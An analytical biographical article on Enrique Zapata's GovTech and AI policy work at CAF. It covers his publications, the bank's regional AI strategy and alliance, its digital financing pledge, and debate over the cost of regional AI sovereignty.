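In September 2020 Zapata applied the GovTech argument to governments' failure to finish the reforms they announce, a problem he knew from Mexico. The Open Government Partnership's *Govtech Startups to Implement Open Government* is another version of the article whose byline gave his title. Members of the partnership write action plans with civil society groups, and an independent body assesses the results. Zapata argued that the plans stall because a small group designs them and then passes each commitment to officials elsewhere in government. This dilutes responsibility and leaves the officials with little incentive to make an effort.

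According to Zapata, those officials need three things:

- political support from senior leaders who understand the open government agenda;
- technical skills and staff;
- money.

Zapata proposed that governments use start-ups to carry out some of the commitments, with help from private investors. He also recommended that countries include GovTech programmes in their action plans, encourage civil society and companies to talk to each other, and tie the commitments to long-term financing.

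The proposal deals well with the second need, skills, because a start-up can bring expertise that a ministry lacks. It deals partly with the third, money, because an investor may cover some of the early cost. Mexico's 2018 AI strategy also lacked money. Neither start-ups nor investors can supply political support, which Zapata listed first. Bringing in a contractor could even dilute responsibility further unless one official remains answerable for the result.

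His four examples also do not fit the claim about start-ups well. They were work on corruption risks in public contracts by the Mexican Institute for Competitiveness; MediCapt, which helps reveal patterns of sexual violence; Visor Urbano, Guadalajara's online system for permits and land data; and a Colombian database on the armed conflict by the company Datasketch. The institute is a think tank, and the charity Physicians for Human Rights developed MediCapt. The examples show that outside groups can help with open government, which is a broader and safer claim.

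Zapata's article barely discusses public procurement, where many such projects would run into trouble. The index gives it more weight, with separate dimensions for procurement frameworks and procurement culture. The distinction is useful because changing the rules may not be enough. Even if the law allows an agency to buy from a two-year-old company, its purchasing officers may still choose a supplier they know because they will take the blame if the new company fails. CAF also found that only a few countries recognised the potential of GovTech firms in their digital government strategies, so officials elsewhere had little encouragement to take the risk.

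CAF gave technical support to three projects, each addressing a different obstacle. Mexico City's purchasing system made it easier for small firms to find and enter tenders. Colombia's GovTech laboratory was meant to connect public bodies with start-ups. The city of Córdoba, in Argentina, was setting up an investment fund for young companies. CAF described it as the first public GovTech fund in the region. National procurement law was harder for the bank to influence because only governments and legislatures could change it.

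### Main publications

CAF's catalogue lists 13 publications under Zapata's name, including the index and his 2020 paper on Mexico with Gomez-Mont. It is unclear whether the other 11 include his shorter articles.

Two further pieces appeared outside CAF. Zapata and Santiso wrote the prologue to *Libro Govtech Iberoamerica 2021*, a digital book on GovTech edited by Ramírez Alujas, Jolias and Cepeda (2021). Zapata also wrote the opening article in *Pódium* (2024), the annual magazine of an education and productivity institute that belongs to the Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI).

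| Year | Work | Co-authors | Main point or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *How GovTech Can Reinvent the State* | None | Buying from start-ups can help governments with tight budgets adapt |
| 2020 | *The GovTech Index 2020* | Pasquarelli, Shearer, Stirling | Spain and Portugal led; conditions in Latin America varied widely |
| 2020 | *Mexico: the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy* | Gomez-Mont | Mexico's experience offers lessons for other governments |
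| 2020 | *GovTech Startups for Open Governments* | None | Start-ups can help carry out open government commitments |
| 2021 | *Ibero-America Backs GovTech Startups* | Santiso | Pandemic spending and the need for economic recovery favour GovTech |
| 2021 | Prologue to *Libro Govtech Iberoamerica 2021* | Santiso | GovTech in Latin America, Spain and Portugal |
| 2024 | Article in *Pódium* | None | The importance of AI for education and productivity in the region |

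Zapata's writing and his job title both moved from GovTech towards AI over these years. Most of the works in the table are short opinion pieces. The index is the only one that compares countries systematically, and the Mexico paper is the only one about a policy he had helped run.

*Govtech y el futuro gobierno* accompanies the index and makes recommendations for GovTech policy. IDEAS/RePEc credits it to Santiso and Idoia Ortiz de Artiñano, not to Zapata.

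### ExperiencIA

There is no good evidence that Zapata wrote CAF's best-known early report on AI, *Experiencia* (2021, styled *ExperiencIA* by the bank). CAF's online record mentions expert contributors without naming them. Zapata was not on the programme for the launch on 15 September 2021, where Mejía introduced the event, Santiso presented the report and others presented the case studies. Guillermo Cruz, a CAF consultant who spoke there about public employment, later wrote the first policy brief based on the report, *Impacto potencial del uso de la inteligencia artificial en el empleo público* (Cruz Alemán, 2022).

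The report still matters to Zapata's career because it set out the bank's position on the subject he would later coordinate. CAF (2021) named three challenges for AI in Latin America's public sector:

1. Governments have to define policies based on ethical principles and carry them out.
2. They need frameworks for governing data and algorithms, with regulation to support them.
3. They have to prepare the workforce, so that people add value to their work as AI spreads.

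Colombia was CAF's main example of success. In its report, CAF credited the country's progress to a long-term vision, coordination between groups, and a short set of priorities in ethics, data governance and regulatory experiments. A senior Colombian official said at the launch event that the government had invested more than $40 million in its strategy. CAF held the event with a Colombian technology centre, Telefónica and Microsoft, and the two companies had a commercial interest in governments adopting AI. But the OECD also ranked Colombia among the region's leaders a few months later.

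### Links with the OECD and the IDB

Zapata's links with the OECD began before he joined the bank. According to his Five Islands AI Conference biography, he represented Mexico at the OECD and the Organization of American States while he was Director General of Open Data. His Open Government Partnership biography also lists him as a member of the OECD's Open Data Experts Group. Neither speaker biography gives dates or describes what he contributed.

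Jamie Berryhill of the OECD and Ricardo Zapata, a digital government consultant, drafted the 2022 OECD/CAF study of AI in the region's governments. The shared surname makes it easy to credit Enrique Zapata with the study by mistake. Felipe González-Zapata, an OECD policy analyst, also contributed, as did Santiso and Mejía for CAF. The study was the first part of a wider review of digital government in Latin America, which the OECD later published with a more detailed analysis of how governments manage data.

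None of Zapata's biographies mentions a post or publication at the IDB. The link between the two banks in this work was Santiso, who had spent about seven years at the IDB. ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, thanked Zapata for his support in its *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2025). It listed him under CAF, with Mauricio Agudelo and Marcelo Facchina, and listed Fernando Vargas under the IDB.

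## CAF's regional agenda for artificial intelligence

In October 2025 Zapata presented CAF's AI strategy in Lisbon at an exchange programme organised by the Latin American Centre for Development Administration (CLAD), an intergovernmental body with 24 member countries. The programme ran from 20 to 24 October with CAF's support, and 15 officials from Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Spain attended to learn how Portuguese public bodies use AI. CLAD lists Zapata as a principal executive in CAF's digital transformation department, a title missing from his older biographies.

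### The Lisbon talk

Zapata's exact words are unknown, but according to CLAD's summary of the talk, he called AI a key geostrategic matter with consequences for the world economy, national security and social equity. He argued that Latin America and the Caribbean had reached a decisive moment and should take an active part in global AI governance. He and Gomez-Mont had made a similar argument in their 2020 paper on Mexico.

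The summary describes the strategy's three pillars only in general terms. The last column of the table restates them as tasks for a government.

| Pillar | Aim | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Accountable AI systems within robust ethical frameworks | Decide who answers for each system, have its algorithms audited and give access to government data |
| Sovereignty | Technological autonomy and regional control | Help pay for regional models and platforms, keep control of its data and invest in regional infrastructure |
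| Governance | Solid institutions | Make a public body responsible for AI, train specialists and work with companies, universities and civil society |

Transparency is the pillar closest to Zapata's record, since he ran Mexico's open data policy. Sovereignty would probably cost the most, though the summary gives no costs or deadlines for any of the pillars.

The strategy is the bank's, and it is unclear how much of it Zapata wrote. CLAD attributes the geostrategic argument to him but the closing appeal to CAF. In that appeal, the bank asked governments to adopt national AI strategies with specific budgets, teach non-experts to use AI, build high-performance data centres and improve connections in remote areas. Zapata had already recommended secure funding in 2020.

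Zapata does not appear to have spoken publicly about risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. At the Lisbon programme, Miguel Moura e Silva of Portugal's competition authority, rather than Zapata, covered the risks of AI in government: biased data, decisions nobody can explain, threats to privacy and officials who lose skills by relying too much on the technology. The Five Islands AI Conference page lists Zapata as a speaker but has no date or text for his talk.

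### The investment figures

The talk used investment figures to show how far the region lags. According to CLAD's summary, the world invested $190 billion in AI in 2023, while Latin America and the Caribbean invested $8.2 billion. The summary also puts the regional sum at less than 1.7% of US investment and about 5% of China's.

These figures cannot all refer to the same year. If $8.2 billion were 1.7% of US investment, the United States would have invested about $482 billion, or two and a half times the world total. The same calculation gives $164 billion for China.

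The figures come from the first edition of the region's AI index, the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA)* (2023), produced by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA. In the index, they cover different periods.

| Figure | Period in CLAD's summary | Period in the 2023 index |
|---|---|---|
| $190 billion worldwide | 2023 | 2022 |
| $8.2 billion for the region | 2023 | None given |
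| At most 1.7% of US investment | None given, but placed directly after the 2023 sums | 2010 to 2021 |
| At most 5% of China's investment | None given, but placed directly after the 2023 sums | 2010 to 2021 |

Private investment in AI across Latin America between 2010 and 2021 therefore came to no more than 1.7% of the US total and 5% of the Chinese total. The error in the reported comparison may be Zapata's, or CLAD may have introduced it when summarising his slides.

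The $8.2 billion is very probably a total for several years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* puts private AI investment in 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. An investment of $8.2 billion in Latin America that year would have been 17% of the US amount and 61% of the Chinese amount, far above the percentages in the regional index.

The index's chapter on research and adoption, *Investigación, Adopción y Desarrollo* (2023), explains that the investment data cover only money coming into a country, because no comparable public data exist on domestic investors. Brazil received 40% of the total. The data come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which takes them from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, according to the documentation for its *Country Activity Tracker*.

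The index labels the world total of $190 billion as private investment, but the two leading countries account for only $60.8 billion in Stanford's data for that year. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of spending, such as company takeovers.

Zapata's broader point still holds. In *Hallazgos principales, IA aplicada y talento humano*, from the 2025 edition of the index, Soto, Durán and colleagues found that no country in the region reached the world average for AI investment relative to the size of its economy. The regional average was about a sixth of the world's. The acknowledgements in the 2023 edition name CAF as its first backer and single out María Isabel Mejía and her team for thanks.

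### The Regional AI Alliance

In Lisbon Zapata also presented the Regional AI Alliance, or AR-IA, which CAF was promoting as a way for governments to work together. Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, CAF and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, form its secretariat. Their job is to write a roadmap and organise annual summits. The alliance has six working groups:

- ethics, human rights and values;
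- governance and regulation;
- talent and the future of work;
- vulnerable groups;
- the environment and climate change;
- infrastructure.

The alliance grew out of ministerial summits on the ethics of AI. Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF organised the first summit, where 20 countries, including Mexico, signed a declaration, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), governments thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as technical secretariat and to help pay for the work.

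| Summit | Main results |
|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | A declaration on ethical AI and a working group led by Chile |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | A roadmap for 2024 and 2025; Uruguay takes over the working group |
| Santo Domingo, 25 and 26 June 2026 | A roadmap for 2026 and 2027; the working group becomes permanent, with the Dominican Republic in the chair |

AR-IA is probably CAF's name for the permanent organisation behind these summits. The two countries in AR-IA's secretariat hosted the last two summits, and the new roadmap's five themes match five of the six working groups, all except ethics. However, the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a database entry that summarises the latest agreement, does not mention the alliance.

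By late 2026 the process had produced three declarations and two roadmaps. The governments credited the 2024 roadmap with progress on regional instruments for governing AI, but the OECD's entry does not list those instruments. The 2026 roadmap is more specific. Over 12 months, the countries are to promote:

- a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation;
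- an open online course on gender and AI;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and on data sandboxes, an idea also found in Mexico's 2018 study.

Most of these would be useful and cheap, and a small country could hardly produce all of them on its own. They are also much more modest than the regional models and data centres in CAF's sovereignty pillar.

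The declarations are political commitments and do not appear to be legally binding. The working group can monitor and update the roadmap, but the OECD's entry lists no penalty for a government that ignores it. The summits are supposed to be annual, yet 20 months passed between the ones in Montevideo and Santo Domingo.

Other forums address many of the same issues. Colombia held its own summit in August 2024, where 17 countries, not including Mexico, adopted the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024). In Madrid on 3 November 2026, the Ibero-American countries launched another AI alliance, also meant to strengthen digital sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from it, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Both had signed the Santiago declaration three years earlier.

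### The $12 billion pledge

CAF has far more money than the summit process. In September 2026 the bank announced that it would double its financing for projects with "significant components" of digital transformation, to more than $12 billion over the next five years. That is an average of about $2.4 billion a year. News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026) lists three areas for the money:

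1. helping public bodies use AI safely, responsibly and effectively;
2. financing connectivity, data centres, processing capacity and cybersecurity;
3. helping companies, especially small ones, turn AI into innovation, better processes and good jobs.

CAF gave no separate sum for AI. It names AI in the first and third areas, and the data centres and processing capacity in the second could also support it, though rural broadband and cybersecurity could take up much of the second area's funding. The pledge also covers projects with a digital component, so a hospital loan that includes a new records system might count in full. CAF is a development bank, so much of the money will presumably be loans to governments.

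Sergio Díaz-Granados, CAF's executive president, spoke for the bank at the Santiago forum where it promoted the pledge. He argued that no country in the region could influence AI rules on its own, and that decisions on data, computing, standards, jobs and security should not be made without the region. Zapata had made a similar argument to officials in Lisbon eleven months earlier. News Millenium does not name him among the participants, and it is unknown whether he helped prepare the pledge.

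### The cost of sovereignty

The main objection to the sovereignty pillar is that regional models and data centres may cost more than they yield. The region has very little processing capacity to start with. Brazil has 92% of the region's total, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), an article on the latest edition of the regional index. Data centres also need new hardware every few years, so spending would continue after they opened.

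Many governments cannot yet pay for their AI plans. Only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for their national AI strategies, and 6.8% of small companies in the region use AI, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). A regional model would do little for a company that has no use for AI or no staff who can work with it. Training and advice might help sooner.

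Two of the Portuguese projects at the Lisbon programme suggest cheaper approaches. The state mint and printing house built Lia, a chatbot that answers questions about legislation. Its 2021 prototypes used a Google language model and covered a single legal act. The developers switched to commercial services from Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, and the version they released in February 2025 covered 4,000 acts. The city of Porto took more care to keep control of its data and models, processing the data in municipal or certified facilities without waiting for a national or regional system.

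Supporters reply that the region can share the cost. Díaz-Granados said that countries that coordinate could pool their capacity, turn local solutions into regional ones and "negotiate from a stronger position". At the launch of the 2026 index, ECLAC and CENIA also urged countries to integrate and share the effort so that they would not depend on the technology giants. Lia's owner, for example, now relies on foreign suppliers that could raise their prices or change their terms.

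ECLAC's ministerial conference on digital transformation aims to move Latin America from merely using AI to capturing the value it creates, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). The 2023 index also argued for regional cooperation, citing common languages, similar social problems and comparable data. CENIA was already leading work on a shared language model when *ILIA 2024* (2024) appeared.

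The reply is convincing for shared computing, common data standards and joint negotiations with suppliers, where each country's costs fall as more take part. It is weaker for building large models from scratch, because the region would be competing with companies that have much more money and computing power. Sharing could also leave most countries dependent on Brazil unless new computing capacity is built elsewhere. It also requires governments to commit money over many years, which the summit declarations do not oblige them to do.
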